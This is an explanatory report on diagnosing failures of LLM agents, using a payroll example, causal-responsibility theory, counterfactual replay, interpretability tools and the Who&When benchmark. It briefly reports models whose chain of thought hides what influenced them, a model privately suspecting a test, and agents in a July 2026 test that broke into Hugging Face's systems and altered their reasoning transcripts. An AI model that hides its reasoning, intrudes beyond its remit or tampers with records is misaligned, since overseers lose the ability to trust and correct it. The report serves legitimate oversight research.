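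Yu and colleagues suggest preferring explanations with fewer actions, fewer people or a lower total cost. Counting actions and people can't distinguish Bob from Carl, because either could have taken the watch with the same two actions.

If the analyst has specified the problem correctly, an explanation always exists, because something did happen. No algorithm can decide for every problem whether an explanation exists, but Yu and colleagues prove that an algorithm can do so under two restrictions. The first is that whether an action is possible must not depend on what anybody knows. An agent that sends a reminder only when it thinks a colleague has forgotten something would break this restriction. The second is that the observation must not involve common knowledge, which is what everybody knows, knows that everybody knows, and so on.

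### The context window: what the agent could have read

An investigator can read the delivery robot's beliefs directly, because the robot stores them as a list of facts, each marked true or false. LLM agents keep no such list. An investigator could try to infer their beliefs from their behaviour, as with the helicopter pilots, but LLM agents rarely follow plans with written starting and ending conditions. The investigator therefore needs other evidence.

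The context window is the text an LLM receives before it produces its next output, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results. An investigator can use it to tell whether the timesheet was wrong or the agent misread it. If the timesheet in the text shows four hours, the false information came from outside the agent. If it shows six, the agent had the right information, and the investigator should examine what the agent did with it. The investigator needs the text exactly as the model received it at S1, because somebody may have corrected the timesheet since, or the software may have cut or summarised it before the model received it.

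The context window shows what information was available, but a model can ignore some of it or form a belief that isn't stated there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, apparently because it had inferred from weak clues that the user's first language was Russian.

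An investigator also can't safely conclude that the agent lacked a belief just because the context window doesn't contain it. Belle's logic allows that kind of conclusion only if the analyst can state everything the agent knows. No analyst can do this for an LLM, because it also has what it learned in training and can draw new inferences.

### The chain of thought: what the agent wrote

Many LLMs write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the payroll agent wrote "the timesheet shows 4 hours, so A's wages are 40", that would be direct evidence of the false belief. But a chain of thought may not be faithful, meaning that it may not show what led to the answer.

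In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed why the model chose its answer. The percentages may not apply to newer models or to agents that use tools.

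Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor for problems than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings compare models, and neither shows how often a model's written reasoning is faithful.

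If a model can't do a calculation without writing down the steps, an investigator can tell that those steps played a part in the answer. But S1 only has to multiply 4 by 10, which current models can do without writing anything, so its written steps may have had no effect on the result.

What the agent wrote is better evidence of its beliefs than what it left out. If it wrote "4 hours" and that text stayed in its context window, the false figure was at least available to later steps. But the agent may have used the timesheet without mentioning it.

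Investigators often have to rely on this evidence anyway. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, some of which the agents had altered.

### Activations: what the model computed

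As an LLM processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They contain information that the model uses but may never write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool, the natural language autoencoder, that translates activations into ordinary text. It uses two LLMs, both adapted from the model under study:

1. The first LLM receives an activation and writes a description of it.
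2. The second receives only that description and tries to reconstruct the original activation.
3. Training rewards the first for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and trains the second to reconstruct activations more accurately.

If another model can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain information about that activation. The finished tools recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. A description can still be false when the reconstruction is good, because the training never checks whether the sentences are accurate.

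The tool found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Nobody can observe the model's beliefs to check these readings directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readings changed as expected. The tool reported suspicion of a test more often in test transcripts than in real conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This supports the readings as a group, but any single reading could still be wrong.

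The descriptions also contain invented details. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, the tool may report that the text names a particular king when it doesn't. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring points in the text. Invented details are a serious limitation in the payroll case, where the question is whether the agent believed "four" or "six". The tool could probably show that the agent was considering A's hours, but it might invent the number.

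An investigator can test whether a representation affects the model's output by changing it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the tool's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. When they made the change strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, so the suspected belief may have affected the output even if an attempt fails.

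Other tools can provide a second reading of what the agent believed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that identifies concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, though they present the result as preliminary. If two tools that work differently indicate the same belief, the evidence is stronger than either reading alone.

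In the December 2026 update, Lindsey argues that it is more urgent to improve and deploy tools that inspect activations directly because models may do more of their thinking silently. Lindsey adds that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. But the descriptions can include invented details, so an investigator should treat each one as a lead that needs support from other evidence.

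These tools also require access to the model. An investigator who has the same model and the exact text it received can recompute the activations after the run. In the July incident, METR, one of the outside investigators, could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, as Henry notes.

### A mistake or a knowing underpayment?

The three accounts of A's missing 20 predict different evidence, although some of the differences are small:

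| Account | Context window at S1 | Chain of thought | Reading of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The timesheet was wrong | Shows 4 hours | Probably uses 4 hours | A's hours, with no sign of concealment |
| The agent misread the timesheet | Shows 6 hours | Probably uses 4 hours | A's hours, with no sign of concealment |
| The agent knowingly underpaid A | Shows 6 hours | May use 4 hours or leave the hours out | Possibly a theme of withholding pay or hiding something |

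An investigator can identify a wrong timesheet from the context window alone. It is harder to tell whether the agent misread the timesheet or knowingly underpaid, because it could write "4 hours" in either case. If the tool's reading of the activations suggested concealment, that would be a reason to investigate further, but the absence of such a reading would not rule out a knowing underpayment, since the tool recovers only part of the information in the activations.

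The investigator could also rerun the step with the same timesheet in a clearer format. If A then consistently received 120, a misreading would become the more likely explanation.

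## Testing a suspected cause by changing it and replaying the run

An investigator who suspects a step can change it, rerun everything that follows and see whether the outcome changes. This is called counterfactual replay. Logical diagnosis cannot establish by itself that S1 caused worker A's underpayment, because it lists only what could have gone wrong. Even if correcting S1 gets worker A the full 120, S1 may not be the cause, because a change can make a run succeed without correcting the fault.

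### When a diagnosis is also a cause

The simplest test of causation is the "but-for" test used in law, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose S1 used last year's rate and produced 40. Without that mistake, A would have received 120, so the mistake caused the underpayment.

The but-for test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. In a well-known example used in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would otherwise have done the same. The test therefore wrongly implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause.

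The same thing can happen in the payroll run. Suppose the payment tool reduces any payment to A above 100 to exactly 100. S1's mistake brought A's total to 100, so the tool didn't cut it. A replay that corrected only S1, making it produce 60, would raise the total to 120, but the tool would cut it back to 100. A would still be underpaid, and the investigator might wrongly clear S1.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition that handles such cases. They describe a situation with structural equations, each of which computes one variable from others, such as "paid to A = s1 + s2". An effect has to depend on its cause only under certain contingencies. In Halpern's 2015 version, an event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

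1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is another value x′, and a set of other variables W, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

The third condition removes irrelevant details. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" is not a cause.

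In the payroll run with the limit, W contains one variable, which records whether the tool cut A's payment. The tool didn't cut it, so the investigator holds that variable fixed and changes S1's output to 60. A then receives 120, which makes S1's mistake an actual cause. To show this by replay, the investigator would have to correct S1 and switch off the limit.

The first condition separates causes from diagnoses. {T1} is a diagnosis because T1 might have sent the wrong amount. If T1 in fact sent the correct total of the amounts it received, it had no error that could have caused the failure.

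But a cause doesn't have to be a fault. The bonus of 60 was correct, yet a bonus of 80 would have brought A's pay to 120. If the model allows a bonus of 80, the bonus of 60 is also an actual cause of A being paid less than 120. Halpern notes that theorists deal with many awkward examples by adding information about what is normal. In the payroll case, that information is the system description, which gives 60 as the correct bonus.

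An investigator who knows the order of events can also remove the irrelevant ones. Khan and Soutchanski (2018), in *Diagnosis as Computing Causal Chains from Event Traces*, start with the action that brought about the outcome and work backwards to the actions that made it possible. For A's payment, the chain would contain S1, S2 and T1, but not S3 or T2. They prove that each trace has only one such chain and that its actions are enough to produce the outcome. The chain still includes the bonus step, which worked correctly, so it shows how the payment came about but does not identify the fault.

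### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures how much a cause matters by its degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1, because changing that voter's vote would change the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

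Bertossi applied these ideas to consistency-based diagnosis with a weak fault model. The analyst leaves the run as it was and changes the assumptions about which components were healthy. A component is a counterfactual cause if declaring it abnormal removes the contradiction by itself. It is an actual cause if it removes the contradiction together with some set of other components, called a contingency set, that would not have been enough without it. Bertossi's result connects these causes to diagnoses:

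- A component is a counterfactual cause exactly when it is a diagnosis by itself.
- A component is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis. The other members of that diagnosis are a minimal contingency set.

A component's responsibility is therefore 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal diagnosis that contains it. The four minimal diagnoses of the payroll run give these scores:

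| Step | Smallest minimal diagnosis containing it | Other steps needed | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | {S1} | none | 1 |
| T1 | {T1} | none | 1 |
| S2 | {S2, S3} or {S2, T2} | S3 or T2 | 1/2 |
| S3 | {S2, S3} | S2 | 1/2 |
| T2 | {S2, T2} | S2 | 1/2 |

Because of this correspondence, a program that finds minimal diagnoses through hitting sets can also calculate responsibility. But the causes it scores are causes of a logical inconsistency between the payroll rules, the bank record and the assumption that every step was healthy, and not necessarily of the underpayment. If S1 used the old rate and everything else worked, T1 still scores 1 even though it was healthy, and the other three healthy steps score 1/2 each.

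The scores also change with the evidence. If the investigator finds a log entry showing that S1 produced 40, {S1} becomes the only minimal diagnosis. T1's score falls from 1 to 0, although the run has not changed. A high score therefore means that a fault in that step could explain the evidence with few or no other faults.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the payroll agent was certain that A had worked four hours, its degree of blame for the underpayment would be 0, even though its calculation was a cause. They add that what someone should have known may matter more in law. Their definitions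 also leave out intentions and alternative courses of action, which are needed for a moral judgment.

### The decisive error

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistaken action in a failed run that, if replaced with a correct one, would make the run succeed. Everything before that action stays the same, and later actions adjust to the correction. When a run has several decisive errors, they choose the earliest. Tools such as TrajAudit search for the decisive error.

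Suppose again that the only fault is S1's old rate. Replacing S1's 40 with 60 makes the run succeed. So does replacing T1's payment of 100 with 120, even though T1 correctly added the amounts it received. Changing a step's output can therefore correct the result even when that step is not faulty.

The definition allows for this because it applies only to mistakes, and T1 made none. But a program that only tries replacements can't determine that T1 made no mistake without a standard for what T1 should have done with its inputs, so the analyst needs a system description for replay too.

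Choosing the earliest step gives the right answer here because S1 comes before T1, but it can give the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose S1 was correct and T1 withheld 20. Raising S1's output from 60 to 80 would cancel T1's error and get A the full 120. If a program accepted every change that rescued the run and then chose the earliest, it would wrongly blame S1.

The result also depends on how success is tested. With the fault in S1, raising the bonus from 60 to 80 would give A 120 but B 140. That repair would pass a check on A's payment alone but fail a check on both payments.

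A failed replay doesn't rule out the corrected step as the cause of the original failure. In the definition by Zhang and colleagues, the actions after the corrected step adjust "to ensure correctness", but a real agent may make a new mistake when it continues, and the run can then fail again.

Some tools don't use replay. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, use the same definition, but have an LLM read the log and judge whether a correction would have worked. They argue that replay can give unstable answers because changing one step often changes the later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents. That is a real problem, but without replay the LLM's judgment is untested.

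Some failures may have no single step that counts as the cause. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 cases from Zhang and colleagues' dataset and found the labelled step uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible error, and correcting any one attempt might have been enough for the task to succeed.

### Failures that need two repairs

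Testing one step at a time can miss joint faults. Suppose three agents compute S1, S2 and S3, and a fourth makes the payments. If S1 and S2 both use the old rate, A receives 40 + 40 = 80. Correcting only one of them raises the payment to 100, which is still wrong, so an investigator who tests them separately may rule out both.

Other failures can be repaired in more than one way. Suppose S1 used the old rate, and a checking step approved the wrong total when it should have sent it back for recalculation. Correcting either step would get A the full amount.

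*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the decisive error from a single step to the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed. This covers failures caused by several steps together, but one smallest set can leave out other corrections that would also work.

*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents Graph-Constrained Joint Replay, a method that looks for every minimal repair set of one or two events. A repair set is minimal if no smaller set inside it also rescues the run. If S1 and S2 must both be corrected, the method returns {S1, S2}. If correcting either S1 or the check is enough, it returns two separate sets, {S1} and {check}.

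The method needs a graph showing which messages and actions depend on which others. It also needs a list of events that it may change. If the list contains the three computed amounts, and S1 and S2 are both wrong, it works like this:

1. It starts at A's payment and follows the dependencies backwards. This step, called slicing, keeps S1 and S2 and drops S3, which could not have affected A's pay.
2. It reruns the workflow without a correction to confirm that it still fails.
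3. It corrects S1 alone and reruns, then corrects S2 alone and reruns. Both runs fail.
4. It corrects S1 and S2 together. The run succeeds, so it returns {S1, S2}.

If one correction had succeeded on its own in the third step, the method would have skipped any pair containing it, because that pair could not be minimal. The method tests a pair only if the two events come from different agents, neither depends on the other, and both affect the same later step.

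The repair sets look like Reiter's minimal diagnoses, but they depend on what the analyst allows the program to change. If the program were also allowed to change T1, {T1} would be a repair set, because a correct payment of 120 would hide both mistakes.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 90 simulated workflows, divided equally among single faults, joint faults and alternative repairs. The method found the complete set of minimal repairs in all 90, using an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for testing every event and every pair of events. Replaying one event at a time gave the right answer for the single faults and alternative repairs, but for none of the 30 joint faults.

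They also ran a 24-case pilot with four agents built on a small language model. An exact calculator did the arithmetic, and the researchers corrupted the numbers that one or two of the agents sent. The method again found every minimal repair set, using an average of 10 model calls instead of 21. Single-event replay again missed all the joint faults. The conditions were easy because the researchers knew where the errors were and each case had only three possible events to change.

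Hiding 10% of the graph's edges at random reduced the share of simulated cases with exactly the right answer from 100% to 55.2%. A missing edge can remove a faulty step from the slice, or make the method reject a pair that it should test. This is a serious weakness when the method is applied to LLM agents, because they can use something they read earlier without mentioning it, and the log then shows no dependency.

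The method also requires a known clean message to substitute for each suspect one. An investigator may have no such message for a step that interprets a request. Because the two events in a pair must come from different agents, the method can't find joint faults within one agent's run. When Li and colleagues tested it on 30 further workflows in which one faulty event depended on the other, it returned no answer for any of them.

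### Reruns that succeed by luck

Because an LLM agent's behaviour varies between runs, a rerun might pay A correctly whatever the investigator changed.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often outcomes change from one run to the next. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. Of these 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs failed at least once when repeated. The model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, was already set to zero.

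A correct final answer is weak evidence of a repair because a rerun can pass with the fault still present. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. The original run failed because the pages it retrieved didn't contain the weather data. A complete rerun lacked the data too, but the agent answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the automatic evaluator accepted the answer.

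Recording the run removes some of the randomness from the replay. Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, which saves every model response and tool result. To replay a run, it restarts the system and supplies the saved results instead of calling the model and tools again. It compares each new request with the recorded one and stops if they differ. At the step under investigation, it applies the change and then lets the system run normally.

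An investigator testing T1 in the payroll agent can therefore keep S1's original output of 40. In a complete rerun, S1 might produce 60, and the investigator would wrongly attribute the resulting difference to the change in T1.

Without any repair, replaying from the recorded steps reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% for complete reruns. The improvement rose from about 10 percentage points when SymTrace reused two or three recorded steps, as it did for most failures, to about 26 points when it reused nine or more.

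Recording the original run cannot control what happens after the change. In one replay, Wikipedia's interface rejected a request that it had accepted in the original run. The model's later choices can also vary.

Luan and colleagues then compared ways of repairing the failures. Rerunning each one from the start up to three times rescued 6.90% of them. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer or giving it another agent's criticism did no better than rerunning. Making a single targeted change at a step that showed signs of trouble, then replaying from there, rescued 20.15%, compared with 3.73% for the same kind of replay from a randomly chosen step.

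The targeted method therefore did much better than chance reruns. But it changed both the choice of step and the instruction given there, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. To test whether the instruction mattered, an investigator could replay the run from the same step without it.

### How many runs are enough?

In DoVer, a tool by Ma and colleagues, an LLM divides the log into separate attempts at the task and proposes a faulty step for each. It then rewrites a plan or an instruction at that point, and the system resumes from a saved checkpoint. Ma and colleagues run each test three times and count the hypothesis as validated if at least two runs succeed.

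The resumed runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on harder web and research tasks and 27.5% of the time on easier ones. With a different agent system, 49.0% of resumed runs succeeded on mathematics problems.

If the task fails again after the change, that counts against the hypothesis only if the agents carried out the change. In one case, the LLM blamed a web-browsing agent for not finding a file that it had already opened. The agent followed an instruction to open the file and the task still failed, which refuted the hypothesis. In another case, DoVer told the agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. Ma and colleagues counted this test as inconclusive, as they did 58–67% of tests on the harder tasks and 29% on the easier ones. After they added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases.

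Two successes out of three can still happen by luck. If an unchanged rerun would succeed 20% of the time, an irrelevant change would pass the test about 10% of the time. If an investigator tested ten irrelevant steps independently, the chance that at least one would pass would be about two in three. To account for this, the investigator should also rerun the agent from the same point without the change and compare the success rates.

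*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) uses a more lenient rule. An LLM proposes three small edits to each step, and the step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if any of them turns failure into success. Under the same 20% assumption, an irrelevant step in a live agent would score 1 about 49% of the time. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, the score can only be 0 or 1 and doesn't measure how many other changes are necessary.

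CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across mathematics, programming and two kinds of web research. It tested the programming repairs by executing the changed code, but for web research an LLM predicted whether the changed run would have succeeded. People checked 30 repairs on each web benchmark and found that 90.9% of the accepted repairs were valid on one and 86.2% on the other.

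The LLM that wrote the edits was also given the correct answer and told not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered performance by 21 percentage points on one web benchmark and 6 on the other. Like overwriting T1's payment with 120, an edit written with knowledge of the answer may supply the right result without showing that the original step was wrong.

### Redrawing a step instead of correcting it

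*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a way to test a step without writing a correction. The program keeps everything before the step, has the same model redo it, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and measures how often the outcome is bad. If A is still underpaid in nearly every run, redoing the step does little to prevent the failure.

Redrawing one step also redraws every later step, which makes it hard to tell which step caused the failure. Suppose the payroll agent opens a folder before S1, and S1 uses the wrong rate in half of all runs. Redrawing the harmless folder step also redraws S1, so A receives 120 about half the time, just as when S1 itself is redrawn. Redrawing S2 leaves S1's output at 40, so A is still underpaid.

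Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which redrawing still has a clear effect, called the point of commitment, which is S1 in this example. The earliest-step rule for decisive errors would instead pick the folder step if it treated every rescued run as proof of a mistake. Shah's rule can also pick the wrong step. If T1 sometimes corrected a wrong wage, redrawing T1 would also rescue some runs, and the rule would select T1 even though the original mistake happened at S1.

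When two steps cause a failure together, Shah uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility between them. A step's Shapley value is the average difference that adding it makes across every possible combination of the other steps. Shah tested this on a simulated three-step run that failed only if the first two steps both went wrong. Correcting either of those two would have prevented the failure, so this is a case of alternative repairs.

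The expected answer can be worked out by hand. The published total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The run therefore fails 100% of the time if both original mistakes are kept, 30% if one is kept, and 9% if neither is. Keeping a step's mistake raises the failure rate by 21 percentage points if the other step is redrawn, and by 70 if the other mistake is also kept. The average is 45.5 points, or 0.455. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant third.

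The test shows that the calculation works when the causes are known, but Shah validated the method only on simulated models. A single number for each step also loses information. An investigator who saw only 0.44 and 0.45 could not tell whether one repair would be enough or both were needed.

### Checking that the replay starts from the same place

A replay can differ from the original run even if the investigator changes nothing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 snapshots of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each snapshot and continued with a fixed policy instead of an LLM. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases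 when the tools failed 20% of the time.

The snapshots had left out the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tool calls would fail. Saving that position removed all the differences. Comparing copies with one another could not have revealed the problem, because every copy had the same error. Comparing only final results would also have missed it, because these were the same in every case.

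Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend replaying the run unchanged, comparing the replay with the original, and reporting how often the two agree. They examined several replay methods, including those of Ma and colleagues, Shah, and Bonagiri and colleagues, and found no report of this measurement for any of them. Exact agreement may be impossible for models that run on a company's servers, where outputs can vary even with identical inputs. In that case, an investigator can compare how often each outcome occurs over many runs.

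The outside world also has to return to its earlier state. Running T1 again with a real payment tool would send A a second payment, so Shah used simulated tools. Some incidents can't be rerun safely at all.

The starting point of a replay affects what the investigator can learn from it. Suppose the investigator restores the system to its state after A received 100, then edits the agent's history to show that S1 produced 60. The replay can show how the agent behaves when it sees the correct amount, but the payment has already gone out. To find out whether S1's mistake caused the underpayment, the investigator has to restore both the agent and its tools to their state before S1 and correct the mistake there.

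## Systems that diagnose LLM agents and how accurate they are

Replaying a run takes time, and some incidents can't be rerun, so most automated tools look for the cause of an LLM agent's failure in its log. Researchers usually test these tools on Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published with their definition of the decisive error.

### The Who&When benchmark

The benchmark contains 184 failed runs in which several agents tried to answer a question, for instance by browsing the web or reading files. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for the question. These "Algorithm-Generated" runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents. These "Hand-Crafted" runs have between 5 and 130 steps.

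Three experts divided the logs among themselves and named the responsible agent and the decisive error in each. They discussed uncertain cases until they agreed. The work took about 84 hours and required checks such as visiting the same web pages as an agent to see whether they contained information it had failed to find.

Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having an LLM do the experts' job. In the all-at-once method, the LLM reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the process on that half until one step is left.

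With GPT-4o, all-at-once was best at naming the agent (53.5% correct) and step-by-step was best at naming the exact step (14.2%). These figures average results across both kinds of run, and across tests with and without the correct answer to the question, which an investigator of a real failure may not have. Without that answer, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the exact step in the Algorithm-Generated runs (13.5% to 16.6%, compared with 19.1% for guessing). On the Hand-Crafted runs, they scored between 3.5% and 8.8%.

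Naming the agent at fault is easier because there are only a few to choose from. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does not test this, since a program can score well by always naming the agent that fails most often.

An error's approximate location was easier to find than its exact step. In the Hand-Crafted runs, all-at-once came within five steps of the labelled error 43.1% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across these runs. That can tell a developer which agent to improve, but it doesn't explain a single incident.

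### The best scores by December 2026

Exact-step accuracy has risen considerably since 2025. The highest published score on the Algorithm-Generated runs appears to be 54.0%, which the BLADE system achieved in the paper of the same name (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026). The highest on the Hand-Crafted runs appears to be 33.3%, which a trained model achieved in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). EMFA, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), came close to both scores.

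The table also includes AgentScope, which Bi and colleagues built, and CHIEF, an earlier graph-based method. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built AgenTracer and described it in *AgenTracer* (2025). They are a different team from the one that created Who&When. Each figure is the percentage of runs in which the program named the exact labelled step without seeing the correct answer.

| Method | Model | Algorithm-Generated | Hand-Crafted | Tested by |
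|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | GPT-4o | 13.5 | 3.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| All-at-once | GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.4 | 18.4 | Jin and colleagues |
| All-at-once | Jev | 50.0 | 24.1 | Guo and colleagues |
| Binary search | Jev | 45.2 | 31.0 | Guo and colleagues |
| AgentScope | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5 | 25.9 | Bi and colleagues |
| AgenTracer | Qwen3-8B, retrained | 37.3 | 20.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
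| CHIEF | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.8 | 24.1 | Jin and colleagues |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4 | 33.3 | Jin and colleagues |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 50.0 | 32.8 | Liao and colleagues |
| BLADE | Jev | 54.0 | 31.0 | Guo and colleagues |

ReCast, EMFA and BLADE, the top three on the Hand-Crafted runs, got about 19, 19 and 18 of the 58 right, which is too close to rank them reliably. ReCast also had fewer steps to choose from, because Jin and colleagues count only the models' own actions as candidates.

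Much of the improvement comes from using a different model to read the log. All-at-once, the simplest method in the table, scores 13.5% on the Algorithm-Generated runs with GPT-4o and 50.0% with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. On the Hand-Crafted runs, binary search with Jev does as well as BLADE. EMFA, however, reaches 50.0% with GPT-4o and only about 40% with three newer models, so its prompts may suit GPT-4o in particular.

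Some published figures are much higher than these but use an easier measure. Bi and colleagues report 77.8% for AgentScope on the Algorithm-Generated runs, counting any answer within three steps of the labeled step as correct. In a ten-step run, always answering "step 5" would be correct if the error were anywhere from step 2 to step 8. All-at-once with GPT-5.1 scored 78.6% on the same measure.

Scores are also higher on Who&When Pro, a 2026 benchmark whose creators deliberately inserted the mistakes. BLADE finds the exact step in 80.9% of the benchmark's Magentic-One runs, but all-at-once with Jev finds it in 78.7%. ReCast gets 91.4% on the benchmark's text tasks after training on some of them. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, the altered step could be identified from the system's progress record. They removed that record before testing, and scores are comparable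 only if other testers did the same.

### AgentRx: an LLM writes rules for each run

AgentRx is closer to consistency-based diagnosis than the other systems here, because it states explicitly what correct behaviour would have been and checks the log against it. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, describe how it works:

1. It converts the log into a common format.
2. An LLM reads the descriptions of the agent's tools, and any written policy, and writes constraints that should hold throughout the run.
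3. At each step, the LLM writes further constraints from the task and from what has happened so far.
4. The program checks each constraint at the steps where it applies. It uses code for exact conditions, such as whether two numbers match, and an LLM for vaguer ones.
5. A judge model receives the run, a list of violations with the evidence for each, and a checklist of nine failure categories. It names a step and a category.

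In one example, an online shop's agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx writes a constraint that checks this number by counting the options in the tool's response, and the number is wrong.

In the payroll run, a constraint might require the wages from S1 to equal the hours on the timesheet times the current rate. If the log shows six hours and a rate of 10, but S1 returned 40 instead of 60, AgentRx records a violation at S1. In Reiter's theory, this violation would be a conflict with only one member, {S1}, so S1 would have to be in every diagnosis.

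AgentRx doesn't draw that conclusion, because Barke and colleagues let the judge override a violation. This is sensible when an LLM wrote the constraints, since some of them will be wrong, but it means the diagnosis has no logical guarantee. A person can still check each violation on the list against the evidence attached to it.

AgentRx also infers less from the evidence than the General Diagnostic Engine would. It checks constraints against the log one at a time and doesn't combine constraints to work out unrecorded amounts, such as the bonus.

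The quality of the constraints depends on what the LLM derives them from. One of the four groups of test runs came from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service task with a written policy. Two other groups came from Magentic-One and from Flash, a Microsoft system that diagnoses cloud-service incidents. These had no policy, so the LLM had only the tool descriptions and the run itself. A constraint derived from a run can repeat the run's mistakes. If the timesheet wrongly showed four hours, a constraint built from it would require S1 to produce 40, and S1 would pass.

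Converting the log is also risky because records with the same structure can have different meanings, as Wang and colleagues warn in their survey.

Even a correctly detected violation can point to the wrong step. In one Magentic-One run, the lead agent planned the rest of its work on the false assumption that a PDF had downloaded. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the run. AgentRx focused on the block, which was a consequence of the earlier mistake.

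### AgentScope: researchers write rules for all agents

Bi and colleagues wrote AgentScope's rules themselves, and the same rules apply to every agent. They call them neural invariants. There is one for each of ten failure modes, such as repeating steps, stopping too early or overlooking relevant information. The rule for an action mismatch says, in simplified form:

mismatch ≡ there is an action nₜ, following a reasoning step nₜ₋₁, such that ¬aligned(purpose of nₜ₋₁, nₜ)

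This looks like a sentence from a system description, but "aligned" is evaluated by asking an LLM whether the action fits the stated purpose. Bi and colleagues argue that predefined invariants make the results more faithful and deterministic than a judge's opinion. The invariants fix which questions the LLM answers, but the answers are still the LLM's judgment.

AgentScope first turns the log into a graph of reasoning and action steps, with a summary of each step's purpose and result. It then runs the checks and keeps every possible failure it finds. Finally, an LLM picks the failure that best explains the bad outcome. Diagnosing one long run of 120 steps took 242 LLM calls and about 12 minutes.

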